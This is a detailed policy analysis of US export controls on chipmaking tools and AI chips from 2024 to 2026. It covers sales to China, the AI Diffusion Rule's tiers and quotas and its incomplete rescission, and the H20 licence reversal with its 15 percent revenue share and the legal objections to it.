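BIS responded in December 2024 with a new foreign direct product rule for tools. A machine made abroad could need a US licence if it contained a chip made with American technology or software. Nearly every complex tool contains such a chip, so the rule could in principle cover the whole industry.

But BIS exempted tools made in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The rule applied to tools made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, even by subsidiaries of American, Dutch or Japanese companies. Applied, Lam and KLA could therefore no longer supply restricted customers from plants in those countries, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still ship from home under Dutch and Japanese law. The obvious explanation for the exemption is diplomacy, since it rewarded two governments that had adopted their own controls, but it left the American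 toolmakers' main complaint largely unresolved.

Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) preferred controls that matched those of allies. A few weeks earlier, the group had praised such controls in *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024), its response to a previous rule on advanced transistor technology. It also praised an exception that let exporters in countries with matching controls avoid US licences.

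The December package also added several large customers to the Entity List, including the chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the House committee has linked to Huawei. The package left out CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. CXMT still fell under the controls on advanced fabs, but those controls did not apply to most of its Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

Applied Materials expected the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies to reduce its revenue by $110 million in one quarter and by about $600 million over its 2026 fiscal year (Hsiao, *Applied Materials warns of revenue hit from expanded US export blacklist*). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) again urged BIS to avoid unilateral controls. BIS soon suspended the rule, after the talks with China.

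### Record sales to China

Chinese customers bought more foreign tools while the US tightened its rules. The table gives China's share of revenue for Applied and Lam, and its share of machines sold for ASML.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, share of revenue | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research, share of revenue | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| ASML, share of all lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |
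| ASML, share of DUV immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |

The Applied figures come from Bullfincher's *Revenue breakdown by Products & Services*, and Lam's come from Bullfincher and the company accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment, Geographic Information, and Major Customers*. ASML's share by revenue was much lower, at 36 percent in 2024, because the EUV machines it sells elsewhere are expensive. Tokyo Electron's was 44 percent that year, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). KLA's was also above 40 percent.

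Lawmakers accused Chinese fabs of stockpiling, and the fabs had good reason to buy tools before another rule stopped them. Some toolmakers told the House committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. Both explanations can be true, since the backlog explains the timing of some deliveries but not why orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled just as newer models became unavailable.

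The surge then faded. Lam's Chinese revenue was almost flat in its 2025 fiscal year, at $6.2 billion, while its sales elsewhere grew quickly, so China's share fell to 34 percent. China's share of Applied's revenue had dropped to about 28 percent by late 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). At ASML, China's share was 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

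These numbers weaken the claim that controls deprive American research of money. Demand for AI chips helped Applied Materials (2025) reach record annual revenue of $28.4 billion, despite the controls. Lam Research's *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2025) shows research spending of $576 million in the quarter to September 2025, up 16 percent from a year earlier. The companies might have spent more with unrestricted access to China, but some equipment makers' executives had played down the danger. In 2022 Wallace said that if KLA's customers chose not to invest in China they would do so elsewhere, and that for KLA "it doesn't matter that much". Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said much the same about his company's growth to 2030.

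### What the House committee found

In an 11-month investigation, the committee collected sales data from all five toolmakers for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It converted euros and yen at fixed rates so that currency swings would not affect the trends. Its totals are approximate because it assumed the companies' figures were accurate and their fiscal years do not match exactly.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. These sales made up 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the Chinese total.

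The committee also looked at sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List or on one of two other US lists of firms linked to the Chinese military, along with their known affiliates. One count included only sales to companies that were already on a list at the time of the sale, and the other included all sales to companies that were on a list by February 2025.

By the first method, the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two foreign companies' sales had more than tripled since 2022. (A footnote describes the American sales as roughly steady, but the fall in the main text fits the revenue shares given beside it.)

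The second method gives a very different result. Companies that were on a list by February 2025 accounted for 20 percent of Lam and KLA's combined revenue in 2024, and 19 percent of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. The committee left out Applied because it had supplied less complete data. American and foreign toolmakers had evidently relied on much the same Chinese customers. The main difference was that the Americans sold far less to those customers once they were listed.

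This is good evidence for the industry's claim that foreign rivals fill the gap, although the ASML figure overstates the effect. ASML's main product has no American competitor, so most of its $2.98 billion was not available to Applied, Lam or KLA. Tokyo Electron's sales are a better test because the company competes with all three.

Lam's sales point to another weakness in controlling tools customer by customer. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that were on one by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suggested that Lam may have shifted sales from restricted customers to substitutes, but did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law. New fabs with large budgets would have approached Lam in any case, and Lam could sell them many tools without a licence until BIS listed them.

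The committee accepted the toolmakers' complaint about unequal rules but drew the opposite conclusion, recommending that the US and its allies ban sales to all of China of any tool useful for making chips at 40 nanometres or below, along with important components. If the Dutch and Japanese would not agree, it wanted Washington to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies too. A 2026 bill, the MATCH Act, later addressed allied alignment.

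### Do tool controls create Chinese competitors?

Chinese toolmakers have grown. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, and their share of the world market from 1.3 to 3.2 percent, according to figures the House committee cited. Naura, the largest of them, makes etching and deposition machines and roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion). SIA's 2024 comments cited a more alarming figure, that local manufacturers won 47 percent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. That figure covers only tenders, while the 14 percent is a share of the whole market. SIA's figure may better indicate where Chinese fabs were heading, but it is a weaker measure of how much foreign equipment they still needed.

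It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. In 2015 China published targets for making its own lithography machines, and its main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, the first in 2014. But fabs that cannot get American machines repaired have a new and urgent reason to try Chinese ones.

SIA and the committee agree that Chinese toolmakers improve by selling to Chinese fabs, but disagree about what those fabs would do under a broad ban. SIA expects them to keep operating and buy Chinese tools. It argues that controls limited to the most advanced tools leave Chinese toolmakers only a small protected market, while controls on older tools give them one large enough to justify much more investment. The committee expects a broad ban to stop the fabs from expanding, which would leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers to learn from and every type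 of machine to develop at once. It argues that narrow controls let the toolmakers replace foreign machines one type at a time while the fabs keep running on imports.

The answer probably differs by tool. China had not produced a commercially viable DUV immersion machine by the time of the committee's report, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype, so a fab denied ASML's machines had no alternative. SIA's warning is more convincing for etching and deposition, where Naura and others already had products to sell.

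## The campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

Until January 2025, buyers in most countries could get advanced AI chips from American companies without a US licence. On January 13, a week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, BIS released a rule that required a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions and quotas that depended on where the buyer was based. Chip firms had fought the earlier controls largely on their own, but cloud companies and allied governments joined them in opposing this rule. In May, BIS dropped it two days before companies had to start complying.

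### How the rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying the most powerful chips (those in 3A090.a) without a licence, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

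The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau. The rules for them stayed as strict as before.

Every other country was in the second tier, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, Mexico, India and Singapore. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were too, though buyers there had needed licences since October 2023. BIS looked at a company's ultimate parent as well as its location. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would not have counted as Swedish because China's Geely owns most of it.

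### The quotas, in H100s

BIS set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), so that one limit could cover chips of different power. Under ordinary licences, buyers in a second-tier country could together receive 790,000,000 TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would presume approval up to that total and refuse everything beyond it. A country could have bought as many H200s as H100s, because the H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP), though more memory, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. But it could have bought only about 22,000 B200s, Nvidia's newest data-centre chip at the time, because each has a TPP of about 36,000.

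| Limit for second-tier countries | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

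Chips imported under the small-order exemption did not count towards a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Twenty unrelated buyers could together import 34,000 H100s a year without using any of the cap, though each had to certify that it was within its annual limit.

Companies that wanted more could apply to become trusted data centre operators, which the rule called "validated end users". A national operator got its own quota in each country where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved it. The quota rose each quarter until the start of 2027, then stayed level through the rest of that year. BIS designed it to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. BIS confirmed in the question-and-answer page of its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that operators' quotas were separate from the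 country caps.

Cloud companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for a "universal" authorisation. One approval let them build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, within limits that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the rule, sets out:

- no more than 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power outside the top tier;
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier;
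- for American companies, at least half in the United States.

Because the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, the biggest cloud companies could place the most chips abroad. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 at home and could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire quota under ordinary licences. A company with 200,000 could have put only 14,000 there.

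In return, operators had to meet demanding security standards, including guards or intrusion detection, annual outside audits and detailed records of where their chips were. They also had to stop relying on any advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

### The control on model weights

The rule also covered the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without training it again. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a presumption of denial for companies based outside the top tier. It also claimed jurisdiction over such models trained abroad on American chips.

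An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 50,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A single buyer with a whole country's quota could therefore have trained a model at the 10²⁶ limit in 2025. But the country quota didn't grow before 2028, while the largest clusters were growing several-fold a year.

BIS exempted weights that the developer had published and the weights of any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. People abroad could still use even the most advanced models over the internet.

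### The administration's reasons

BIS wanted to extend its controls, which had dealt with small numbers of chips going to adversaries, to large numbers going to everybody else. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and argued that only a worldwide requirement would let it see where chips went. It also wanted the largest training clusters and the most advanced models to stay in countries where the risk of theft or diversion was low.

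BIS accepted that the technology had economic benefits that the United States could not realise alone, and that American developers might need data centres abroad. It used quotas and authorisations to try to get foreign companies to accept American security terms in exchange for chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

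### Nvidia appeals to the next president

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS released it. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) reported that Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, so a worldwide quota would mainly restrict Nvidia's sales.

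Finkle (2025) addressed much of his statement, published on NVIDIA's blog, to the next administration. He credited the first Trump administration with having "laid the foundation for America's current strength and success in AI" and closed by looking forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". Companies rarely side so openly with an incoming president against a sitting one, but Biden had a week left in office and Trump would decide whether to keep the rule.

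Finkle also accused the government of restricting "mainstream computing applications", which was an exaggeration. The worldwide licence requirement covered Nvidia's most powerful gaming card, but BIS extended an existing exemption so that sellers could ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the bottom tier without applying for a licence.

### Oracle, the trade groups and Microsoft

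The trade groups SIA and SEMI wrote to President Biden to complain about the rule before it appeared, according to a Reuters report cited in Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). SIA's president, John Neuffer, then said the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry, and risked handing strategic markets to competitors.

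Oracle, which sells cloud computing and was expanding quickly abroad, campaigned harder than most chip companies. Its *America Last* (2025) mocked the list of allies for including French Guiana (as part of France) but not India, Brazil, Mexico or Saudi Arabia. It also described TPP as a term "made up out of thin air", though BIS had been using TPP, which industry experts helped define, since October 2023. Oracle's stronger complaint was that a trusted operator would have to calculate its computing power worldwide before it could install any chips abroad. SemiAnalysis subtitled its analysis "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". Oracle had a smaller fleet than Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so it would have reached the percentage limits sooner.

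On January 13 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could comply with the rule's security standards. In a blog post on February 27 he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but remove the quantity limits for second-tier countries. He argued that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. This change would have benefited Microsoft, which could afford the security requirements more easily than a small rival and would no longer have faced the 7 percent limit.

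Foreign governments also objected to the rule. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and on the day of the rule's release two European commissioners said they were concerned about restrictions on the other 17. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that buys a lot of American weapons, objected to its place in the second tier.

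The new administration initially left the rule in place, and BIS updated its public tally of country quotas as late as February 10. In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. At the end of the month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Washington that the government should help American AI technology spread faster.

### The case for keeping it

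The AI developer Anthropic was the rule's most prominent corporate supporter. In its submission to the government, it said that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage. The government had just restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and Anthropic warned that any delay to the Diffusion Rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. It also argued that Chinese chips, even those with specifications matching American ones, were hard to produce in quantity and used far more power, so controls would be most effective if imposed early.

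Anthropic also proposed letting second-tier countries with strong security obtain more chips through agreements with Washington, and asked BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s for orders without a licence. Orders within that limit could be worth tens of millions of dollars, and smugglers could set up several companies to use the exemption repeatedly. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales" and said American companies should concentrate on innovation.

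OpenAI took a middle position. In March it proposed to the White House keeping the three tiers but opening the top one to more countries if they committed to what it called democratic AI principles. Both AI companies were short of computing power, so they also had a commercial interest in how many chips went to foreign buyers.

### Testing the objections

The complaint that the rule burdened allies was largely fair, although the burden varied a lot between countries. Most second-tier countries needed far fewer chips than their quota of 50,000 H100s. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, among the most powerful in Europe, has fewer than 11,000 chips of similar power, and chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the quota. For such countries, the main burdens were paperwork and the insult of being placed in the second tier.

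A few countries with large data centres faced a real limit on chips. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which also named India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the losers. These countries could still get more chips through trusted operators, but usually an American company would own the chips or the host government would have to reach an agreement with Washington. A government might object to either condition even if the total number of chips was generous.

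The warning that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap was much weaker as a claim about 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who took over BIS under Trump, told Congress that June that he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China, which would leave few for export. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that chips below the performance threshold did not count towards second-tier countries' quotas. A buyer who ran out of H100s could therefore turn to Nvidia's H20 before considering Huawei. A data centre that installed advanced Chinese chips also could not have become a trusted operator.

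CSIS made a better version of the argument by focusing on software. It thought countries that could not count on American hardware would lean towards open-source AI, where Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were the most active contributors. Unlike Huawei, DeepSeek did not need factories to supply the world, since anyone could download its models. But those models ran well on Nvidia chips, and the quota did not stop countries from running them on chips they already had. The danger CSIS described would have come mostly from treating friendly countries as suspects for years, an effect that is hard to measure and that nobody had the chance to observe.

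BIS said it had spent the past year studying the problem with other departments and the intelligence agencies, which weighs against the charge that the rule was rushed. It mentioned no comparable consultation with industry, and it published no proposal for comment, though the law didn't require one. Still, the claim that the rule was drafted "in secret" went too far, since the trade groups knew enough about the draft to complain to Biden before the rule came out.

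BIS gave companies 120 days to comply, until May 15, and set the same deadline for comments, so officials could not have considered all the comments before the obligations began. This was a poor schedule for a rule that affected most of the world's countries and included quarterly quotas for individual companies. BIS probably chose it because the inauguration was approaching.

### The announcement of May 13

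The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

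Both the industry and foreign governments had made these arguments. But Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on May 13 with Huang and other executives, and he could hardly have promoted American AI there while his government was about to enforce a quota on his hosts. Either the arguments or the trip could explain the timing.

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned about letting American chips train AI models for Chinese companies, and another listed ways to spot buyers who might divert chips to China. The third covered Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made these chips in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars companies from dealing in goods if they know of such a violation, so anyone who used the chips, including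 companies outside the United States, risked punishment.

In the first version of its press release, BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (Akin, 2025) notes that the bureau had issued an updated release by May 16. The text now on the BIS website mentions only "risks". Even the softer version helped Nvidia, because it gave foreign data centre operators that had considered Huawei a legal reason to avoid it, in the same week that they no longer had to worry about a quota on American chips.

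### The Gulf deals

Nvidia announced on May 13 that it would supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. AMD also announced a partnership with Humain, worth up to $10 billion. Two days later, Trump unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a large AI campus, where American cloud companies would work with the Emirati company G42. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

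One year of those imports would have been ten times the UAE's three-year quota under ordinary licences, even if the chips had been no better than H100s. This comparison somewhat understates what the Diffusion Rule allowed, because trusted operators had separate quotas. As an approved national operator, G42 could have built up the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Its share of the new imports over three years would be a similar number of chips, but each would be more than twice as powerful as an H100.

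The American companies' share would have been the bigger problem, because to put 400,000 chips in one country within the 7 percent limit, they would have needed about 5.7 million chips worldwide between them. An agreement of this size would therefore have required an exception under the old rule, and the new administration preferred to negotiate each country's access separately. That gave Washington something to trade and made access depend more on a government's relations with the president.

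Deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. The new chips are so powerful that either approval alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's three-year country cap, but both were far below the numbers in the May headlines.

### The rescission that BIS did not publish

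More than a year later, BIS had not published the promised rescission in the Federal Register. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, 2026, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule and that the rule "remains legally in effect". Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm review, also found no formal rescission. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the official online code of regulations still contained the rule's exemption for allies on August 7, 2026.

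Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked GAO to review the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not submitted the order and had not said whether it would, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, though the government was not enforcing it.

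This left compliance staff in an awkward position. In June 2025 one adviser told a BIS advisory committee that she would tell clients "to comply with the rules as they are published" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Officials were promising tougher penalties at the time, and a future administration could change the enforcement policy.

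The incomplete repeal also put an older control in doubt. Since 2023, Chinese companies' subsidiaries had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule narrowed one part of that control to less powerful chips, because its new worldwide requirement already covered the most powerful ones. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a literal reader might have concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy H100s without a licence. BIS ruled this out in guidance on May 31, 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. By then the confusion had lasted a year, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) warned that exporters could have broken the 2023 rule by accident.

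The Diffusion Rule's replacement was mainly a sales programme. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which set up a national effort to get American AI technology adopted abroad. The Commerce Department asked for public comments that autumn, with an initial deadline of November 28 (Federal Register, 2025), and then invited companies to propose export packages between April 1 and June 30, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike the Biden administration, which had capped foreign purchases and consulted only after publishing its rule, the department took comments first and set no cap. Companies still needed licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

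## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15 percent revenue share, April to September 2025

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia never paid, and it sold few of the chips because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

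### The April licence requirement

Members of both parties had asked the government to restrict the H20 after DeepSeek's models became famous in January 2025. Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House at the end of that month, and in early April he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On April 9 NPR reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner.

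That same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. According to Nvidia's securities filing, quoted in TipRanks (2025), the requirement applied to exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies based there or with a parent there. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia had announced that day that it planned to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. If the dinner and the investment pledge were meant to prevent restrictions on the H20, they did not succeed at first.

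The new terms covered the H20's fast memory and full-speed links, which the 2023 limits had not covered. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with cheaper memory. According to Reuters, its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the 1,400 limit the government had set in April.

Officials told Nvidia they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences for chips going into one, even if the chips are otherwise free of controls. It counts a system as a supercomputer if it can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large server room. An H20 performs about 44 trillion, so

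200,000 ÷ 44 ≈ 4,500 H20s

Large Chinese AI companies were buying far more than that. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said Tencent had already put H20s into a facility used to train a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule. Whether Tencent had breached the rule would depend partly on how closely it packed the chips. An exporter cannot easily check how a customer arranges its servers, so officials might have preferred to license every sale.

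Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million. In its results for the quarter to April 27, Nvidia (2025) reduced its charge to $4.5 billion, for H20 inventory and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in H20 revenue the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

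These sums were large even for Nvidia, but the company kept growing. In the quarter to July 27 Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China, yet its revenue rose 56 percent from a year earlier to $46.7 billion. Its research spending rose 39 percent. The industry's old argument that American research depends on Chinese sales was therefore hard to apply to Nvidia, and Huang put more weight on who would supply China's developers.

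### The July reversal

On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on May 28, Huang said the licence requirement had in effect closed a $50 billion market to American companies. He said Nvidia could not weaken the H20's generation of chips any further to comply. He also disputed the assumption that China could not make its own AI chips.

Huang met Trump again on July 10. Quartz reported that he had made his case directly to the president and to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. On July 14 Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China. The government had "assured" the company that it would grant the licences, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. AMD received similar news about the MI308.

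BIS did not change any published rule, so the H20 still needed a licence, but officials had promised approval while Nvidia was still filing its applications. The other departments that review applications may have agreed privately beforehand, but the promise left them little room to object afterwards. Nvidia later told investors that the government had begun reviewing the applications in late July.

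Newsday (2025) reported that Huang, in Beijing on July 16, played down his part in the decision. He had good reasons to, since he was courting Chinese customers and officials, and Trump likes to be seen making his own decisions. The meeting four days before the announcement suggests that Huang's case mattered, but it does not show that Trump would have decided differently without it.

### Dependence on American chips, or a trade for magnets

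Officials gave two main reasons for the reversal. Lutnick gave both of them on July 15.

He told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding the three best grades of chip. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that if Nvidia could not sell in China, Huawei would have the whole market and could use the income to compete abroad.

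The reasoning depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because developers who move to Huawei's chips have to rewrite and retest some of their code. A Chinese company that can buy H20s can put off that work. Huawei then has fewer customers to fund its next chip and fewer engineers finding faults in its software. A moderately good American chip could therefore slow Huawei down without giving China the best hardware.

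But China would also gain computing power. Kessler, the head of BIS, expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Reuters reported in late July that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more. Chinese companies were short of chips and would probably have bought the H20s as well as everything Huawei could make, so most H20 sales would have added to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. Developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would still have had less reason to switch to Huawei's, as the software argument held. But the administration was accepting a large, immediate increase in Chinese computing power in exchange for a less certain delay to Huawei. A group of national security experts argued against this trade in a letter later that month.

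Lutnick's other reason was the trade talks. On April 4 China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. American and Chinese officials discussed the restrictions in Geneva in May and in London in June. Lutnick said of the H20, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in both cities.

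Bessent had told a Senate hearing in June, however, that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Another senior official, Kevin Hassett, had said before the London talks that the United States would not relax restrictions on the H20. The two men may have been protecting a negotiation, or the administration may have presented the reversal as part of the deal afterwards, when critics asked what the country had got in return.

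China's account leaves the reason for the reversal uncertain. Its commerce ministry said the United States had approved the sales on its own initiative. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had instead been asking for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips. If so, Beijing would not have conceded much in return for the H20, and its later treatment of the chip is consistent with that. The trade explanation still has better support than most, because two cabinet secretaries gave it on the record and Washington had lifted its restrictions on chip-design software for the same purpose less than two weeks before.

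The explanations are also compatible, since a government looking for a concession to offer China would naturally choose one that a large American company had been asking for. But the more the magnets explain the reversal, the harder it is to take the April warning about supercomputers at face value. The H20 did not change between April and July, and officials did not say the risk had gone away.

### Fifteen percent for the government

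In early August Nvidia still had no licences. Huang met Trump at the White House on August 6, and within days BIS began to issue them. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China.

Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15, and he called the H20 "obsolete". (The story of Huang bargaining down from 50 percent, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, takes from Huang's interview with lawmakers, concerns a later 25 percent charge on the more powerful H200.)

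Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, described less orderly discussions when lawmakers questioned him under oath in December 2026. He said Trump had been "casting around", asking what would happen to the business at 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent. Teter said Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls were not "bargaining chips" or "casino chips". Bessent called the arrangement a trial that the government might extend to other industries. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on August 12 that the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it".

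The security objection to the revenue share is that taking 15 percent of the price does not make H20s less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chips don't help the military, the government has no security reason to restrict them. A defender could reply that many sales fall between these extremes and that the public should get something for accepting a small risk. But earning money from every licence also gives the government a reason to approve doubtful ones.

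### The two legal obstacles

The first obstacle to the revenue share is the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, which forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The law has no exception for large sales or for companies that offer to pay.

The government could argue that it was not charging for the application, since the companies would owe money only when they sold chips. This reading is possible but strained. Officials expected the money because they had granted licences, and a ban on application fees would have little effect if BIS could collect the same money after approval.

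The second obstacle is the Constitution's Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so a new statute could remove the first obstacle but not this one.

The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for a service. In *Pace v. Burgess*, from the 1870s, it upheld a 25-cent stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in the package. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court struck down a harbour charge on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, because that value was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the harbour. The H20 payment would have had the same fault at 120 times the rate, because reviewing a licence for $1 billion of chips does not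 cost BIS $150 million.

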